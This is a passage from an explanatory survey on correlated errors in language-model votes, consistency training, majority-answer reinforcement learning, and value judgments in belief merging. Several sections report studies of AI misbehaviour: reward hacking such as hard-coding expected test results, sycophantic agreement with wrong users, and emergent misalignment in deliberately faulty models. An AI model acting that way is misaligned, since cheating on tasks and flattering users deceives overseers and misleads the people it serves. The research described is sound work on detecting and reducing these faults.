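This number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a million votes are worth fewer than two independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. Within groups of items that had the same correct verdict, the correlations between judgments on the main part of the test were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

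A model's answers can therefore agree with each other and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. A few questions may have had wrong answer keys.

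Larger models may make this worse. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes and counted the wrong answers that stayed the same in all 15 samples. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. A vote can outweigh scattered errors but not consistent ones, so voting can correct a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

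### Different wordings of the same question

Paraphrasing the question could help if a model's mistake depends on the wording. Answers to paraphrases are less alike than repeated samples, since one wording may be more misleading than another, but they still depend on the same weights.

Although the participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, for 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested that question, with an average of two or three participants per question. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, to different attempts at competition maths did not make a model's errors more varied.

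Changing a question's format can reveal agreement that doesn't depend on its content. When Ding shuffled the answer options in 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and the model's choice stayed the same across orders for only 35% of questions. The sample is small, but some of the original agreement evidently came from the position of an option. Agreement that persists after shuffling is better evidence of truth, though answers based on a factual misconception would also continue to agree.

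### Agreement between different models

Models from different companies have different weights, so they might be closer to independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Methods such as ConCoRD depend on this kind of judgment to find contradictions.

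| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | about 94% |
| Error rate when all nine agreed | 9.1% |

If the models' errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Weighting the models by accuracy hardly helped, even with access to the correct answers. Those answers were the majority verdicts of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

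Other tests also found strong correlations:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on forecasting questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.
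- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

The last result fits an argument by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, that voters' competence and their independence are in fundamental tension.

Some evidence is more favourable. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Their questions were open-ended, which allows many more wrong answers than a short list of options. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts for labelling products was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

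The correlation between voters' errors doesn't by itself determine how much a majority vote helps. Suppose 101 voters are each right on 60% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. If they all copy one voter on 39% of the questions and vote independently on the rest, the majority is right about 83% of the time. If the correlation instead arises because some questions are harder for everyone, the majority is right only about 63% of the time, by Bay and Yearick's approximation. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this second kind of dependence. In that model, some error remains however large the committee becomes, and the dependence can change how many votes a committee should require before accepting a claim.

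### Shared errors that leave no contradiction

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

rate of false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving both error rates reduces it to 4.2%.

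This helps explain why choosing models from different families made little difference in their tests of 15 open models. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 between them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher between families. The second model's accuracy usually matters more than whether it comes from a different family.

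Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing any correct answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

The check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers contain no contradiction. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It catches the fewest when the models are most consistent, because a model trained to give opposite answers to opposite claims rarely accepts both. The lower bound then approaches zero no matter how many false beliefs the two models share.

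## What happens when models are trained to agree with themselves

Agreement is good evidence of truth only under certain conditions, such as when errors are independent, but consistency training rewards it regardless. Deductive Closure Training made a model more accurate in its tests. Other kinds of consistency training have changed how models behave, including how readily they cheat on tasks or give in to a user who is wrong. The effects depend heavily on what the model was like before training.

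### Copying the answer to a neutral question

A sycophantic model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Pres and colleagues treat this as a consistency problem, because adding "I think emus can fly" to a question about emus should not change the answer.

Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, applies this idea in three steps:

1. The developer asks the model a question in neutral form and saves its answer, y.
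2. The developer adds a misleading cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B.
3. The developer trains the model to give y to the altered question as well.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces, where p is the probability the model assigns to the saved answer:

loss = −Σ log p(y | x), summed over the altered versions x

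BCT therefore has an explicit rule for resolving contradictions. When the two answers conflict, it keeps the answer to the neutral question without checking whether that answer is true.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* and tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. They trained the model only on questions in which a user suggests an answer, then tested it on nine kinds of misleading influence. As a control, they also trained a copy of the model on its own answers to neutral questions. The table shows how far some of these influences shifted the model's answers, in percentage points.

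| Influence | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight influences left out of training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training carried over to some unfamiliar influences but did not make the model more consistent in general. A model can learn to ignore a user's opinion and still contradict itself when someone rephrases the question. When Chua and colleagues asked the same question in ten wordings, the trained model's answers varied as much as the control's and slightly more than the original model's.

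Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training, or ACT, which works on the model's hidden states instead of its answers. It minimises the average squared distance between the hidden states for the altered question and those the original model had for the neutral one. The comparison covers only the words at the end that both prompts share. The next table shows how often models resisted a user's wrong suggestion:

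| Model | Original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 64% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 87% | 89% |

Accuracy on the neutral questions never fell by more than 2.5 points. But both methods assume that the model already behaves well when a prompt contains no misleading cue. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, the training could make the model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to avoid this.

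### Seven methods and four deliberate faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, they built 108 models with deliberate faults from seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each experiment had three phases:

1. Train a model on examples that give it one fault.
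2. Have the faulty model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to turn its answers into training examples. In one case, the model answered each of 500 prompts three times and kept the answer it was most confident in.
3. Train the faulty model on those examples, and compare how often the fault appears before and after.

The four faults were:

| Fault | Training that caused it | Test | Average rate before phase 3 |
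|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: scoring well without doing the task properly | Examples of low-stakes cheating | 24 tasks, including programming tasks where the model can hard-code the expected results | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training | Risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions, most of them unrelated to finance | 18% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Similar problems in which the user's answer is wrong | 78% |
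| Spurious correlation: relying on an irrelevant clue | Restaurant reviews in which the positive ones mention ambiance | Reviews that break this pattern | 40% |

Besides ACT and BCT, Africa and Mani used five methods that generate training examples:

- **Self-Confidence** samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- **Diverse-Decoding** produces three answers with different procedures for choosing words, and a separate ranking model picks one.
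- **Multi-View Consistency** asks for a direct answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured data format. It keeps the direct answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
- **Self-Refinement** has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
- **Self-Rewarding** has the model grade its own answer from 0 to 5, and trains on the answer with the grade attached.

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The last row also includes the 70-billion-parameter models.

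| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
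| Share of runs that reduced the fault | 63% | 72% | 50% | 25% |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, sycophancy mostly rose, and spurious correlations showed no overall trend. Results varied widely between runs, often by more than the average change. Once Africa and Mani corrected for testing 28 combinations of method and fault, six results remained statistically significant. ACT and BCT reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while ACT and Self-Confidence made sycophancy worse. (The paper counts 602 runs, but its statistical tables cover 682, apparently because the total includes 80 runs for ACT and BCT together while the tables include 80 for each.)

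The large effects of ACT and BCT should be interpreted with caution. Models trained with them scored only 28% and 26%, respectively, on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. A model that has lost that much ability may stop cheating because it is no longer able to cheat.

### Does picking the best answer spread the fault?

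Africa and Mani study methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that if the probability of a given fault never falls as the score rises, picking the highest-scoring answer produces the fault at least as often as picking one at random, and adding more candidates never lowers that rate. If the probability never rises with the score, picking the highest-scoring answer produces the fault at most as often as picking at random, and adding more candidates never raises the rate. Both results follow because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than the score of a single random answer.

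Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer has the fault 50% of the time. The best of three random answers has a high score with probability 7/8, so it has the fault 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 57.5% of the time. With more candidates, this rate rises towards a limit of 60%.

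A developer can measure η before training. In most of Africa and Mani's cases, η varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, too little to explain the larger changes. Reward hacking also fell when each prompt had only one candidate, which left nothing to choose between. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, Self-Rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22% of its starting rate with one candidate per prompt, but did not reduce it at all with eight.

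The source of the answers made more difference. Replacing half of the training answers with those of the original 8B model roughly doubled the reduction in reward hacking, from 20% to 39%. Replacing half with answers from a stronger 70B model nearly eliminated reward hacking, which fell from 25% to 2%. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the distribution of answers. The training examples differ overall from what the faulty model usually produces, and training on them changes the model even if nobody selects the better ones.

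As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, but it rose by an average of 4.1 under the five methods that generate training examples. They infer that training on the model's own answers is enough to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and that scoring and selection contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

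The evidence about sycophancy is weaker. Only 30% of the control runs reduced it, a share not much higher than under most of the five methods. When Africa and Mani compared matching runs, only Multi-View Consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than the control did. Most of the other methods also chose words partly at random, which the control did not, so they differed from it in more than selection.

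The effect on sycophancy also depended on the model's earlier training. Under the same five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had further trained with human feedback to act as an assistant. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Africa and Mani take the difference in sycophancy as a sign that training with human feedback protects against the rise. A base model given consistency training before human feedback would not yet have that protection.

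### Errors that survive every wording

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, so training them to be consistent could disrupt the cheating. Their sycophantic models gave much the same praise and confirmation each time. Africa and Mani measured this difference by comparing the answers that an 8B and a 70B model gave to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

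That comparison shows how much two models differ, not whether one model's fault persists across wordings. The control also reduced reward hacking without requiring any agreement, so instability under a consistency test can't be the whole explanation. The results from the larger 70B models are suggestive: reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suspect that reward hacking is more coherent in larger models, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

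The same idea could apply to beliefs, although this is an inference from behaviour, since none of these experiments measured what the models believed. Suppose a model is asked in five different wordings whether emus can fly, and answers that they can twice and that they can't three times. Training it to agree with its majority answer would remove the error. If it answers that they can all five times, there is no contradiction to fix, and training on these answers would probably make the false belief firmer. Following the majority could also remove a true belief that appears in only two of the five answers.

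Stability could also explain why BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in ordinary models but increased it in Africa and Mani's. An ordinary model usually answers a neutral question without flattery, so training it to copy that answer when a prompt invites flattery makes it less sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, and the researchers report that the models' answers to neutral prompts were often sycophantic too.

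It is unclear how this explanation applies to the paper's example, in which the neutral prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no opinion to agree with. The loss of general ability under ACT and BCT may also have affected the results, since the model that graded the sycophancy test had to label even confused answers as either "agreed" or "corrected". Repeating the experiment with models that keep their abilities would help to separate these explanations.

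Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and to test the model again afterwards. For beliefs, the equivalent would be to check a model's most consistent answers against an outside source before training on them.

### Training on the majority answer

Another form of consistency training treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. At each step, the model answers a question several times, and training rewards every answer that matches the majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can reinforce an error. When the majority answer is wrong, rewarding it makes the model give that answer more often, so the next majority is more likely to be wrong. The share of wrong majorities rises sharply as questions get harder.

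Suppose a model says that emus can fly in 60% of its answers, and each training step uses nine answers. The false answer is the majority answer in about 73% of steps. If training raises the false answer's share to 70%, it is the majority answer in about 90% of steps.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models this way on multiple-choice questions with ten options. They treated a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the answer did not change afterwards on any of the 1,792 decided questions. When two options start close together, chance in the first few rounds of sampling largely determines which one wins. Such a repair rule can therefore settle a contradiction partly by luck and then make the result permanent. The experiments covered only single-letter answers, so free-form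 answers may behave differently.

The size of the reward adds to the problem. Many developers use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group and usually divides by the spread. If a share v of the answers match the majority, each of those receives √((1 − v) ÷ v), and each of the others receives −√(v ÷ (1 − v)):

| Share matching the most common answer | Signal for each matching answer | Signal for each other answer |
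|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 99% | +0.10 | −9.95 |

At the bottom of the table, a rare dissenting answer gets a severe penalty even if it is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this penalty as a cause of collapse, where a model's answers lose all variety. At the top, a small group of matching answers gets a strong reward even though the agreement is weak. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds the reward unless one answer is clearly ahead, much like postponing the repair of a doubtful contradiction. Withholding the reward does not protect against an error that the model makes almost every time.

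Collapse can lead a model to give answers that have nothing to do with the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of its samples. The paper shows two of the model's solutions after 846 training steps. In each, the model works out the correct result, such as 68.4 grams of sucrose, and then gives 0 as its final answer. Both earned the full reward because all the samples agreed on 0.

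### When wrong majorities cancel out

Majority training nevertheless often improves models. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the combined effect of training on many questions. All questions share the same weights, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, with the rest coming from the other questions in the batch. If wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the correct labels push in a common direction.

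Wilson and colleagues compared the weight changes that majority labels would cause with those that correct labels would cause. In five models, the expected directions were the same within measurement error. They then made some correct labels wrong on purpose. In the next table, 1 means that the expected update points in the same direction as with correct labels, and a negative number means that it points away:

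| Share of wrong labels | Errors at random | Errors that follow a shared rule based on answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error.)

Cancellation can even correct answers that the model usually gets wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority answers to maths problems, then tested it on hard problems that were not in the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66. Drawing new samples from the original model would have corrected about a third as many by chance.

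Correct labels still worked better. On the full test of 500 problems, majority training raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The errors from different steps also accumulated over nine steps, slightly faster than they would have if their directions had been random.

These results are compatible with those of Hwang and colleagues, who trained repeatedly on one question or a small set, whereas Wilson and colleagues used 256 varied problems at each step. Wilson and colleagues expect majority training to do worse when prompts repeat often enough for errors to build up, and to fail when many errors share a source, such as a widespread misconception.

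For beliefs, this suggests that a false general rule is more dangerous than an isolated mistake. If a model wrongly believes that emu eggs are white, training on questions about other subjects may outweigh that one bad label. But if it believes that all birds can fly, its majority answers about emus, ostriches and penguins will all be wrong in the same way, and training on them may strengthen the rule. Wilson and colleagues tested maths problems, not beliefs about the world, so this too is an inference. A developer could test it by giving one model a false rule and another as many unrelated false facts as the rule implies, then training both on their own majority answers.

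## Whether the choice of rule carries value judgments

A developer who trains a model on its own majority answers has decided that the more frequent belief should win. Logic doesn't require this, so some would call the decision a value judgment. That could mean any of three things:

- Repair rules reflect epistemic values, which are standards for good beliefs, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power.
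- Repair rules reflect moral or political values.
- Developers bring in moral or political values without noticing.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A developer could choose a rule for purely scientific reasons, or openly choose one for moral reasons.

### Epistemic values in entrenchment

Gärdenfors's account of entrenchment as usefulness in inquiry or deliberation supports the first claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this usefulness as "epistemic value". A reasoner who gives up an observation to save a law of nature values explanation over caution, because the law covers far more cases than the observation and could be wrong about any of them.

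The deliberation half of the definition also lets in practical aims, because deliberation means working out what to do. A belief about which mushrooms are poisonous is useful in deliberation because people want to stay alive. A developer could try to exclude these aims by ranking beliefs only on their role in inquiry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) attributes a similar ideal to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who allowed research to rely on values such as accuracy and consistency but not on moral or political ones. It objects that nobody can draw a sharp line between the two kinds.

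A rule for resolving contradictions can carry a value judgment when the beliefs are moral. Suppose a model believes that lying is always wrong, and also that a woman was right to lie to a man who was hunting her friend. A rule that protects general beliefs over particular ones keeps the principle and gives up the judgment about the woman. While that preference is about explanation in physics, in ethics it favors one side of an old dispute, because many philosophers think a clear judgment about one case can refute a principle.

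### How much evidence is enough

The main argument that moral values enter even factual questions comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
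4. Making value judgments is therefore part of a scientist's work.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The first requires much more evidence because a mistake could kill someone.

Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands in handling this risk, but may not replace evidence, so wanting a drug to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

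The same argument applies to repair rules. Suppose a model holds three beliefs about an invented medicine:

- The drug is a sedative (0.85).
- If it is a sedative, it is not safe with alcohol (0.8).
- It is safe with alcohol (0.9).

They cannot all be true. A soft-rule method multiplies the credences for each possible world, as in the emu example. The most probable way to resolve the contradiction is to drop the conditional, and the worlds where the drug is safe have 77% of the total score.

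Let A be the cost of telling users that the drug is safe when it is not, and B the cost of warning them when it is safe. With a credence of c that the drug is safe, reassurance has an expected cost of (1 − c) × A, and a warning has an expected cost of c × B. Reassurance is the better choice when

c > A ÷ (A + B)

| What a false reassurance causes | A | B | Threshold | Better answer at a credence of 0.77 |
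|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drowsiness | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | "It is safe" |
| Dangerously slow breathing | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | A warning |

The evidence is the same in both rows, so a method that trains the model on the most probable consistent labels would teach it in both cases that the drug is safe. For a single yes-or-no claim, choosing the more probable label means using a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if wrongly accepting the claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

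### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave decisions to the people who have to act. The same hypothesis may guide many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold would suit them all. (This is the Jeffrey after whom philosophers named Jeffrey conditionalisation.)

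His reply is a good argument for training models on credences instead of true-or-false labels. A model that keeps the figure of 0.77 can warn a user about slow breathing and still be less cautious when the only risk is drowsiness.

Rudner also argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that this probability is correct. An obvious reply is that people can have a degree of belief without accepting any further claim about it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, strengthens Rudner's argument by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An adviser has to choose what to tell policymakers and in what form, and that choice can lead to mistakes with serious consequences.

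The same problem arises with language models. Users mostly want answers in words, so someone has to decide when "probably safe" becomes "safe". The probability also depends on earlier decisions. If the developer makes the conditional about sedatives a hard rule, the credence that the drug is safe falls from 0.77 to 0.57. Making the conditional a hard rule means accepting it as certain, which is the kind of decision Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

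Inductive risk also affects conclusions that nobody acts on immediately. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a machine-learning contest that tested how well programs could predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that these outcomes are hard to predict could make policies less effective, while the opposite mistake could waste public money on algorithms that do not work. Developers face similar risks when they decide whether a few tests are enough to show that a consistency method is safe. Jeffrey's reply therefore removes some value judgments from a model's stored beliefs, but not from the design of its training or from its answers.

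### Where a training method makes these choices

Deductive Closure Training treats trusted seed documents as true, and Calanzone and colleagues do the same with a database of facts. Choosing which source to trust is hardly a moral choice when the facts are about albatrosses, but it is a political one when the source is a government's list of terrorist organisations or a textbook that shows a disputed border.

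Giving every source the same weight is not neutral either. *Merging with unknown reliability* (2021) compares it to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when nothing is known about them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning content in all the open training datasets it studied, and a strong correlation between the political stances in the data and those of the models. If developers took an entrenchment ordering from the training text, as the VAL-Bench paper suggests, this imbalance could affect which beliefs survive.

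However, a correlation does not show that the content caused the stances. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a political test, but that the political content of the fine-tuning data made no difference. The study covered only a few models.

Developers also choose which rules are hard. Some train models on a constitution, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour. The constitutions used in the experiments in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) rank principles that can conflict, such as privacy and autonomy. The researchers could reverse one priority and leave the surrounding rules unchanged, so consistency alone cannot show which order is right. Where principles conflict without a stated priority, annotators and training algorithms have to choose between them, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes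 that this gives them a lot of discretion.

The weight on consistency, λ, is another choice. Using the same λ for every topic penalises a contradiction about emus as heavily as one about a dangerous drug. A high λ can also favour vague answers, and whether a model should be vague about abortion or immigration is partly a political question.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had to make several such choices in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They trained Qwen3-14B to treat opposing political subjects alike, using one reward for balanced language and another for helpful answers. Rewarding only balance would encourage evasive answers, and rewarding only helpfulness would encourage the model to argue for whatever the user wanted. In their tests, the balance score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%.

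In this method, "balanced" means halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both written by another model. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the two answers are lopsided, the trained model will have the same bias, and that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus position. Someone also had to decide which subjects count as counterparts, such as Obama and Reagan.

The choice between majority and arbitration can also be a moral one. Minimising the sum of distances minimises the sources' total dissatisfaction, while leximax first reduces the dissatisfaction of the worst-off source. In the earlier example of five samples, switching from the sum to leximax reduced the dissenting sample's distance from 3 to 2 but increased the total from 3 to 6. Overruling a sample harms nobody. But if the sources were five communities with different moral views, the developer would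 be choosing between the greatest total satisfaction and protection for the least satisfied, which is a familiar dispute in moral philosophy.

### When one source decides everything

A developer might hope to avoid such disputes by listing fair conditions and choosing a method that satisfies them all. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some reasonable conditions on voting cannot all hold together. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, prove a similar result for merging. Their sources can supply full rankings of possible worlds instead of only sets of beliefs. The theorem assumes at least two basic statements, and these conditions:

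| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Basic postulates | The result satisfies the integrity constraint, depends only on the sources' states and the content of the constraint, and changes in an orderly way as the constraint gets stricter. |
| Standard Domain | A source may rank any three worlds in any order, including ties. |
| Pareto | If every source ranks one world above another, so does the group. |
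| Independence | How the group ranks two worlds depends only on how the sources rank those two. |

Any operator that meets all these conditions is dictatorial, meaning that every group contains one source such that whenever that source ranks one world above another, the group does too.

Independence is the most demanding condition. Suppose three sources rank the possible identities of a bird in a blurred photograph. One ranks emu above ostrich above rhea, another ostrich above rhea above emu, and the third rhea above emu above ostrich. Two of the three rank emu above ostrich, two rank ostrich above rhea, and two rank rhea above emu, so comparing the birds two at a time produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

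Adding up the ranks gives a three-way tie instead. This method has no dictator, but it violates Independence because the comparison between emu and ostrich also depends on where each source ranks the rhea. Methods that use the largest distance avoid a dictator in the same way. The theorem also does not apply directly to sources that supply only plain beliefs. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez show, for a language with two basic statements, that such sources cannot express enough different rankings to satisfy Standard Domain.

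Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, avoid the impossibility in another way. Each source gives each world a number for how implausible it is, and adapted versions of Arrow's conditions can then all hold without a dictator. This works only if all the sources use the same scale. Suppose one source uses the levels 0, 1 and 2, and the common scale runs from 0 to 5. The source's middle level could become 2 or 3, and the source may have no information for choosing between them.

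For factual questions, developers can check whether two models' credences are comparable by testing whether the models are right equally often when they report 0.8. They have no such check for moral questions, even though the credences look like they are on a common scale.

Whether it is objectionable to have a dictator, a source that the rule always copies, also depends on the subject. Copying one source is reasonable if it is the most accurate. In the test on Colombian law, for example, the best single model was more accurate than the majority vote of fifteen models. But copying one source is unfair if the sources are people with an equal claim to influence the result.

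### Whether a source can gain by misreporting

A merging method is strategy-proof if no source can get a result it prefers by misreporting its beliefs or wishes, even when it knows what all the others will report. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2007) gives the example of three friends planning a holiday. Marie would accept staying at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long trip to both the seaside and the mountains. The table shows the Hamming distances when she reports this honestly and when she leaves out the long trip. In both cases, the four options not shown have higher totals than the winners.

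| Holiday | Marie, honest | Marie, misreporting | Alain | Pierre | Total if honest | Total if misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, short | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mountains, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seaside, long | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Seaside and mountains, long | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If Marie is honest, three holidays tie for the lowest total, including a long seaside trip she does not want. If she misreports, only two holidays tie, and she would accept both.

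Whether a source can gain depends on how its satisfaction is measured. Everaere and colleagues consider three main measures. Under the weak measure, a source is satisfied if the result is compatible with its position, while the strong measure requires the result to imply that position. The graded measure is the share of the possibilities left open by the result that the source accepts. A source's position is complete if it allows only one possible world.

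| Method | When no source can gain by misreporting |
|---|---|
| Drastic distance, combined in any way | Always, under all three measures |
| Hamming distance, sum | Under all three measures if the source's position is complete. Under the weak and strong measures, also if there are only two sources and no integrity constraint. |
| Hamming distance, leximax | Only under the strong measure, and only with two sources, no integrity constraint and a complete position |

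A fourth measure is how close the result comes to the source's position. Under this measure, both sum and leximax can be manipulated with either distance, even with only two sources that both have complete positions.

Under leximax, a source can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one source accepts the first two of three proposals and another rejects all three. The merged result accepts exactly one of the first two. If the first source instead claims to accept all three, six outcomes tie, including its true position.

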